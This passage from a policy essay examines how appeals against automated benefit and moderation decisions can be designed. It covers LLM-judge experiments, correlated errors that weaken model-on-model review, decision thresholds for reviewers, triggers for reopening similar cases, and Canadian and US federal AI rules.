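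Driscoll's article describes the system as rolled out. Nevada doesn't appear to have published any results since then. The most useful results would be how often referees change a draft and how often the drafts they sign turn out to be wrong.

### Language models as judges

An agency could instead have a second AI system check the first. Human judges do not set a very high standard for that system to meet. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, reports extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assign cases at random.

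In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, on an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was a military commander who had supplied forces that committed war crimes, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding those crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some versions of the case included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that supported reversing it. The defendant was remorseful in some versions and openly contemptuous of the court in others, which shouldn't have affected the answer.

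GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the defendant was remorseful and the precedent supported conviction, it upheld the conviction every time, but only 40 per cent of the judges upheld it. Overall, sympathy influenced the judges but not the model, and the model followed precedent more closely. The model never reached a result that contradicted its own written reasons, while three of the judges did, although the judges had only an hour.

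Posner and Saran's figures imply that the model upheld 98 per cent of convictions when precedent supported them and still upheld about 76 per cent when precedent pointed the other way. They suggest that it may have a bias towards affirming. Judges upheld even more of the convictions that went against precedent, about 86 per cent, but a bias towards the original decision is a serious fault in a reviewer whose job is to find mistakes.

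A newer model, GPT-5, did better on a different problem. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), it had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, a question first given to 61 federal judges. GPT-5 made no errors, while the judges often departed from the legally correct answer. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges. He argues that law students apply rules just as rigidly, and few people would want students as judges (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

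That objection matters less for Pike, who doesn't need the agency to bend the rule out of sympathy. She needs a reviewer to catch a factual error, but both experiments gave the decision-maker the facts, and the war crimes case included an agreed statement of facts. If somebody wrongly tells GPT-5 that Pike earned the hospital's wages, the better it applies the benefit rule, the more reliably it will stop her payments.

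To find the facts, a reviewer has to notice that the attendance sheet conflicts with the payroll entry, decide which is more believable, and perhaps work out that a telephone call would settle it. Current models may be good at the first step, since they can read a long file quickly. But the Nevada system failed in this way when it didn't gather information from every document, and a perfect score on choice of law wouldn't have revealed that.

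There is some evidence that AI models can be better at legal reasoning than at getting facts right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,042 questions. The best model got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. On short written answers, the models averaged 0.51 out of 1 for explaining how two legal concepts differ, but only 0.24 for naming the judge who had decided a case. They had no documents or internet access, so a model given Pike's file should do better. A more relevant test would give models complete case files, some containing a false entry, and count how many of the false entries they found.

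### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose one model decides benefit cases, another reviews them, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will get only 10 of the first model's 100 mistakes wrong too. If they tend to fail on the same cases, it will miss more. For two models with the same error rate *e*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together):

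chance that the reviewer is wrong when the first model is wrong = *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*)

With an error rate of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that the reviewer misses a mistake is 0.55. It would miss 55 of the 100 mistakes, instead of the 10 it would miss if its errors were uncorrelated, although its overall accuracy is the same.

Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore not provide an independent check. In the Colombian study, models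 that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, which was worse than the best model alone.

These percentages don't measure how many mistakes would get past a second model, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. Pike's case has only one possible wrong answer, to stop her payments, so two models that are both wrong about her must agree. More directly, Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and found that each marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted errors that it shared with them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Errors in forecasts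 differ from errors about a person's past wages, so an agency would have to measure the correlation on its own cases.

We can understand automation bias in the same way. A referee who forms her own view before reading the software's draft will make some mistakes, but mostly different ones from the software's. If she reads the draft first and anchors on it, she is more likely to repeat the errors she is supposed to catch.

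Disagreement between models can still help. At least one of the 15 models in the Colombian study was right on 98.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, so an agency could send a person every case on which its models disagree. But some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions, so with that many models the person would have to review about two-thirds of the cases.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

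Some institutions have staff check a sample of decisions before issuing them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals over disability and other benefits, did this for nearly 15 years. It picked about 5 per cent of its judges' draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft.

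Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus evaluated the programme in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using records of almost 600,000 cases. Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in other respects. The study found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to a court or how often the court reversed the Board.

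Ho and his colleagues blame the programme's design. The Board also used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, and a team that looked harder for errors would have lowered the reported accuracy. Nevada's contract carries a similar risk, since state workers decide whether the system their agency has paid for meets the 90 per cent target. The Board's reviewers were also looking for legal errors, so the study is better evidence about incentives than about how well lawyers spot a false medical record.

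### Whether people think appeals are fair

An appeal that rarely corrects mistakes might still make people feel fairly treated, as psychologists who studied courts and workplaces found. The effect seems less dependable when software made the decision. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran an online experiment on social media moderation for *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None of the kinds of appeal they tested made people rate the decision as fairer, or the system as more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal did. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, which a ruling on one post can't address.

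Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) that people appealing an algorithm's decision preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. People considered human review with participation the fairest, partly because they thought it gave the reviewer the best chance of understanding their situation accurately. Nevada's claimants get a hearing, a referee and perhaps a faster ruling, so the process could satisfy all three preferences even if the referee spends only three minutes on the draft.

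## How should an appeal against an AI decision be designed?

People can like an appeals process that leaves most wrong decisions in place, so a designer also needs to know when a reviewer should change the result. The simplest case is a reviewer with one file who isn't sure who is right.

### When to override a single decision

Let *p* be the probability that the outcome is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a wrong outcome in place, and *R* the loss from reversing a right one. If she leaves the outcome alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If she overrides it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*R*. She should override when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which simplifies to:

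*p* > *R* / (*L* + *R*)

A claimant who loses a subsistence benefit such as Pike's by mistake may go hungry, while an agency that restores it by mistake can usually recover some of the money. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, *L* is 9, *R* is 1 and the threshold is 0.1. The reviewer should then restore the payments if there is more than a one in ten chance that the agency has identified the wrong woman.

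Suppose a platform has banned an account for threatening to shoot somebody. Restoring it by mistake could put the victim in danger, so *L* might be 1 and *R* might be 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If the owner says a hacker made the threat and the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true, the ban should stay. But if the owner earns her living through the account, *L* might also be 4, and the threshold would fall to 0.5.

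The rule doesn't account for how people respond to it. In the earlier example, 20 of the agency's 1,000 matches were wrong, and the 60 people who complained included all 20 victims. A complaint alone makes *p* one in three, so a reviewer with a threshold of 0.1 could restore payments to all 60 without checking any files. Once claimants discovered this, more of the 980 who were correctly matched would complain. Once 180 of them had complained, *p* would fall to 0.1 and a complaint alone would no longer be enough.

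It also leaves out the cost of review and the reviewer's option to find out more. If *p* is one in three, overriding immediately has an expected loss of two-thirds of *R*, so a telephone call that settles the question is worth making if it costs less than that.

The rule's omission of rights is more serious. If a reviewer restored benefits in cases where *p* was just above 0.1, nearly nine in ten of those people would not qualify, and the law probably gives her no power to pay them. The low threshold is therefore easier to defend for continuing payments while somebody checks than for making the final decision. Other people's reliance on an outcome fits the rule better because it can count towards *R*, though it is hard to quantify.

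A critic can object that the arithmetic hides a political choice, because nobody measured the 9. An official who thinks that paying an ineligible claimant damages public trust in the system could set *R* at 9 as well. The threshold would rise to 0.5, and claimants would not see the judgment behind the formula.

The reply is that every appeal system already contains such weights. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and an agency that won't read a letter after the deadline behaves as if *L* were zero. If the weights are public, claimants can at least argue about them. This is a good reply as long as the agency doesn't choose the weights, since it saves money by refusing people. Reviewers should also use broad bands of probability, since nobody can tell 0.10 from 0.13.

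### Whether the decision takes effect during the appeal

A good threshold doesn't help people who can't get a proper review. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. A person may not know why she lost, or may get an explanation she can't check. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer with no clear standard. Or she may win and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in her record. Better explanations solve only the first problem. The others depend on how the institution designs its appeals process.

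The institution has to decide, for instance, whether to suspend its decision until the appeal ends. Pike needs her rent money now, and an Australian tribunal takes a median of 16 weeks to finish a benefits case, which is a long time to live without a subsistence payment. Suspension also gives the agency a reason to hurry, because it must keep paying until the appeal ends. An agency that has already stopped paying can save money by being slow.

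The argument against suspending a decision during an appeal is that people with hopeless cases will appeal to keep the payments coming. This can hurt them too. If 100 people appeal and 70 lose, the agency will ask those 70, who may have no savings, to repay 16 weeks of benefit. A reasonable compromise is to continue payments for anyone who gives a reason an official can check, warn them that they may have to repay the money, and let them decline the payments.

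The account used to threaten someone should normally stay banned during the appeal. OMB, the White House budget office, accepts in its guidance to federal agencies that some automated safety measures have to take effect before a human can approve them. But the platform could instead make the account read-only, as the Oversight Board suggested, so the owner can reach her messages but can't post another threat.

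### New evidence and missing records

Errors of fact are often discovered through documents that the first decision-maker never saw. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide to EU data protection law, repeats official advice that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected, and have the authority to change the decision.

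If an appeal is open to any new evidence, some people will take less care with their first reply. The reviewer may also decide a case that the original office never had a chance to consider. The institution can deal with this by giving that office a few days to consider new evidence before the review begins, much as the dispute body User Rights does with platforms. If someone deliberately withholds evidence, the reviewer can make her pay for the delay, which is better than deciding the case on facts known to be false.

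If the institution has lost the evidence or won't send it, the person should usually win the appeal, although, as with the default decisions against platforms, winning doesn't show that the person was right. The harm each side could suffer can help to decide the remedy. If Pike's agency can't produce the payroll entry, it should resume her payments. If a platform can't produce a post that supposedly threatened someone, restoring the account could endanger the victim, so a fine that grows every day until the platform finds the post would be safer.

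Institutions can prevent some of these disputes by keeping the software as well as the files. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires most federal departments to document automated decisions. If a department uses a vendor's proprietary software, the vendor must hand over every released version for safekeeping. Without the old version, nobody can rerun a decision made before the vendor updated the program. The government also keeps the right to test the software and to let outsiders audit it.

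### Fresh decisions and late appeals

A reviewer who finds a mistake can replace the decision or send the case back to the agency. Replacing the decision ends the dispute, while an agency that gets the case back may take months and reach the same result. But the agency may have records and expertise that the reviewer lacks, and its staff may learn more if they redo the work themselves.

These reasons apply to different parts of the decision, so the reviewer can handle those parts separately. A tribunal member can decide that Pike never worked at the hospital, then give the agency two weeks to calculate what it owes her. If the agency misses that deadline, Pike's own figure should apply. The order should also require the agency to remove the false link from its data. Otherwise the software will find the hospital wages again next month, and Pike will have to appeal again.

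The case for finality is stronger in some settings than in others, which supports short deadlines for appealing arbitration awards and long ones for benefits decisions. In the arbitration example, the supplier and the builder each stand to lose $12,000 from a mistake, so *L* and *R* start out equal and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose that five years later the builder has spent the money, and repaying it would do him four times as much harm as the mistake does to the supplier. The threshold is then 0.8. But nobody makes plans that depend on Pike's payments staying stopped, so *R* hardly changes over the same period and her threshold is still about 0.1.

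Old cases are also harder to judge, since employers close and people forget what happened. An agency could address this by setting a deadline of several months for most appeals and accepting late ones that rely on a document an official can check quickly. The deadline should run from the day the person learns of the decision, and a general notice about automation isn't enough to tell them. Carney notes that from 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use software for significant decisions, but a claimant is unlikely to learn from a privacy policy that her own benefit is about to stop.

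### Who reviews the decision and whether the ruling binds

*Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice, lists conditions for human oversight. They include access to all the information needed to evaluate a decision and freedom to act independently without fear of repercussions, such as a bad mark for every override.

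An outside reviewer is safer from this kind of pressure, but she is usually slower and knows less about how the agency works. She also needs different evidence, because even an independent judge will probably believe the payroll entry if that is all she sees. A second AI model likewise needs data that the first didn't use. The agency should then measure how often the two models fail together on its own past cases, because a different brand name is little evidence that they make different mistakes.

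Many institutions have one or two internal reviews before the outside one. These can correct easy mistakes cheaply, but people drop out between stages. If two internal reviews correct nothing and half of the appellants give up after each, only a quarter will reach the outside reviewer. Institutions can avoid most of this loss by having a single internal review and automatically forwarding every appeal they reject to the outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage insurers must do.

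The ruling should bind the institution in the case the reviewer decided, since otherwise the institution could ignore the rulings it dislikes. The main objection is that reviewers make mistakes too. That is a reason to let the institution appeal to a court, and perhaps ask the court to suspend the ruling in the meantime, but not to let it ignore the ruling. Platforms have a stronger objection than agencies, because a private dispute body would be ordering a company to publish something, but a court could hear that objection too.

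It is less clear how far a ruling should affect other cases. Since Robodebt, Australia's guidance has included a duty to follow the tribunal's reading of the law. Such a duty wouldn't help another woman with a common name, because a ruling about Pike's wages settles only a question of fact.

### Decisions that nobody appeals

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* (2026) quotes Britain's data protection regulator, which describes the country's new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Such a right does little for people who never use it. Carney cites the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever, who found that the British social security system had virtually no way of using individual appeals to correct systemic errors.

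An agency can look for these errors by choosing decisions at random and checking them properly, which for Pike's agency would mean telephoning the employer. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of decisions, the chance that a sample of *n* decisions contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Two per cent of the agency's matches are wrong, so a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong match. At $20 a call, the audit costs $3,000. The same sample has only a 14 per cent chance of including a fault that affects one decision in a thousand. For a 95 per cent chance, the agency would need about 3,000 calls, costing $60,000. Random audits are therefore a good way to find common faults, but they are expensive for rare ones. Auditors can use successful appeals to work out where to look for rare faults.

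The auditors should decide each case before they learn what the software decided, and the agency should correct the mistakes they find as well as count them. The auditors should also report to somebody outside the programme. The Board of Veterans' Appeals showed that auditors have little reason to look hard for errors when their results are used to judge their own institution.

### A trigger for reopening similar cases

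If an appeal or an audit reveals a fault shared by several cases, the agency can reopen all of them. A rule written in advance, here called a trigger, requires the agency to do so.

To see how the trigger could work, suppose that in 2,000 of last year's 50,000 matches, the software relied only on a name and a birthday, and the employer was more than 100 miles from the claimant's home. Of these, 600 are wrong, but the agency doesn't know it.

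1. Staff record the cause of every reversal. When three reversals in a year have the same cause, the agency must identify all the cases that share it and stop making new decisions on that basis. If 30 per cent of the 600 victims appeal, three of them will win within about a week.
2. The agency checks a random sample of 100 of the 2,000 cases, for $2,000. It finds 30 errors, which means that the true share is probably between 22 and 40 per cent.
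3. It compares this share with two limits. A $20 call that could prevent a $3,000 loss is worth making if more than one case in 150 is wrong, so the agency must check the other 1,900. The share is also above the 0.1 threshold for subsistence benefits, so the agency resumes everyone's payments while it makes the calls.
4. It pays back the 600 people, without asking them to apply.

| What the agency does about last year's payments | Victims repaid | Other people repaid by mistake | Cost of calls |
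|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for people to appeal | 180 | None | At least $3,600 |
| Checks all 2,000 cases | 600 | None | $40,000 |
| Repays all 2,000 people without checking | 600 | 1,400 | None |

Checking every case returns $1.26 million more to people who were entitled to it than waiting for appeals does. Repaying everyone without checking makes sense only if the records no longer exist or checking costs too much. The other 400 wrong matches are scattered among 48,000 cases. Calls for those cases would cost $960,000 and recover at most $1.2 million, so an agency short of staff might leave them to random audits.

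The trigger has to be compulsory because the agency loses money when it works, spending $40,000 on calls and then paying out $1.8 million. Internal reversals and settlements have to count towards the three, because tribunal rulings about this fault would come years apart if appeals were as rare as in Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has recommended that Australian agencies report trends in tribunal outcomes, including settlements, to senior managers every quarter and use them to set targets for improvement. That would help managers notice a fault, but it wouldn't oblige them to reopen anything.

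A trigger can't work unless causes are recorded. Carney explains that nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases at the tribunal, so Royal Commission staff had to find them by reading debt files and looking for people whose earnings were suspiciously identical from one fortnight to the next. Doing the same for the department's internal reviews wasn't feasible, so nobody knows how many people lost a review and gave up.

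Repaying people automatically matters because those who never appealed are also the least likely to fill in a claim form. If the agency invited the 600 victims to apply and 240 did, it would keep the money it owed the other 360. Some people will have moved, changed banks or died, which is a reason to try harder to find them or to hold the money for them, but not to make everybody apply.

Reopening a group of cases can also reveal that some people were overpaid. The agency could correct their future payments without demanding the excess back, since they have probably spent the money in good faith and the mistake wasn't theirs. This does cost taxpayers money, and critics may call it one-sided, but if the agency could use reopened cases to collect old debts, claimants would have good reason to fear a neighbour's successful appeal.

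The method works well for some platform decisions. When Meta discovered that it had confused a legal Ethiopian party with a banned group, it could have searched for every removed copy of the same press release, which is easier than finding every claimant with a common name. The method is poorly suited to arbitration, where each award belongs to two parties who agreed that it would be final. If the American Arbitration Association found that one version of its software misread invoice dates, it could warn everyone whose case had used that version, but it couldn't reopen their awards on its own.

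### Canada's directive

Canada's directive is one of the more developed sets of rules for government automation. It took effect in 2019, and the government has amended it several times. A department must fill in a questionnaire about each system, publish the results and apply safeguards based on the system's score. Whatever the score, the department must also monitor the system's outcomes and give people any applicable way to challenge its decisions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025.

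The questionnaire is a public example of the political weights discussed earlier. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum, is at Level III, or high impact. With 60 points for precautions, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 text, software may make Level II decisions alone, while a human must make the final decision at Level III.

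The questions about precautions include some on audit trails and the appeal process, so a department that offers an appeal can earn points towards removing the human from the first decision. This exchange is fair only if people use the appeal and it corrects mistakes. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question. On the risk questions, this can make a system look safer because the department knows less about it.

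The directive would probably cover Pike's case. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that use approximate data matching to present information to an official, even if the official makes the final decision. It excludes software that only does calculations or applies simple criteria set by law. Something like Robodebt's averaging ought to be covered because it replaced a compliance officer's judgement about whom to pursue, though an official might try to exclude it as a calculation. According to the guide, the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. This is a large gap, since tax authorities ran both the Dutch childcare benefits and the British flight-data checks.

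The directive is weaker on correcting other people's cases. The 2023 text asks departments to monitor outcomes but doesn't tell them what to do for people whom a faulty system has already harmed. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, proposed that appeals be timely, effective and easy to use, and that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to "identify issues and take corrective actions". Recording overrides is the first step in triggering a review of other people's cases, but a department could satisfy this wording by repairing the software without revisiting past decisions.

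### US federal guidance

In the United States, OMB issued its current guidance in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. It presumes that systems that decide who gets federal benefits or look for benefit fraud are high-impact. Agencies must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and may adapt an existing appeal process instead of creating a new one. They must also test their systems and have humans review them periodically, where feasible. The guidance doesn't require agencies to reopen earlier decisions when they find a fault.

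The newer memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration issued in 2024. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) finds that the change narrows people's remedies. The older memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by AI that could harm their rights and to let them opt out, while the newer one relies on appeals after the decision. As in Britain, people who don't know they should appeal have lost some protection.

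An agency has to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, which is a stronger sanction than most such rules contain. But its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede the agency's critical work, and limited pilot programmes are exempt. The definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans, so the guidance might not cover Pike's matching rule or Robodebt's averaging.

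Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use. The State Department listed two high-impact systems but gave no information about an appeal process for either. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, had neither published an update nor replied.

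Agencies have removed some systems from the rules by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy decided that two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the agency that must meet the requirements also decides, at least at first, whether they apply.

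This evidence concerns paperwork, not wrong decisions. Even paperwork has been a problem for some time. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules had verifiably been taken. Neither Canada nor the United States appears to have published figures on how many people got a wrong decision corrected because of its rules. Both could collect these figures by recording, for each system, how many decisions people appealed, why reviewers reversed any of them, and how many similar cases the department then reopened.
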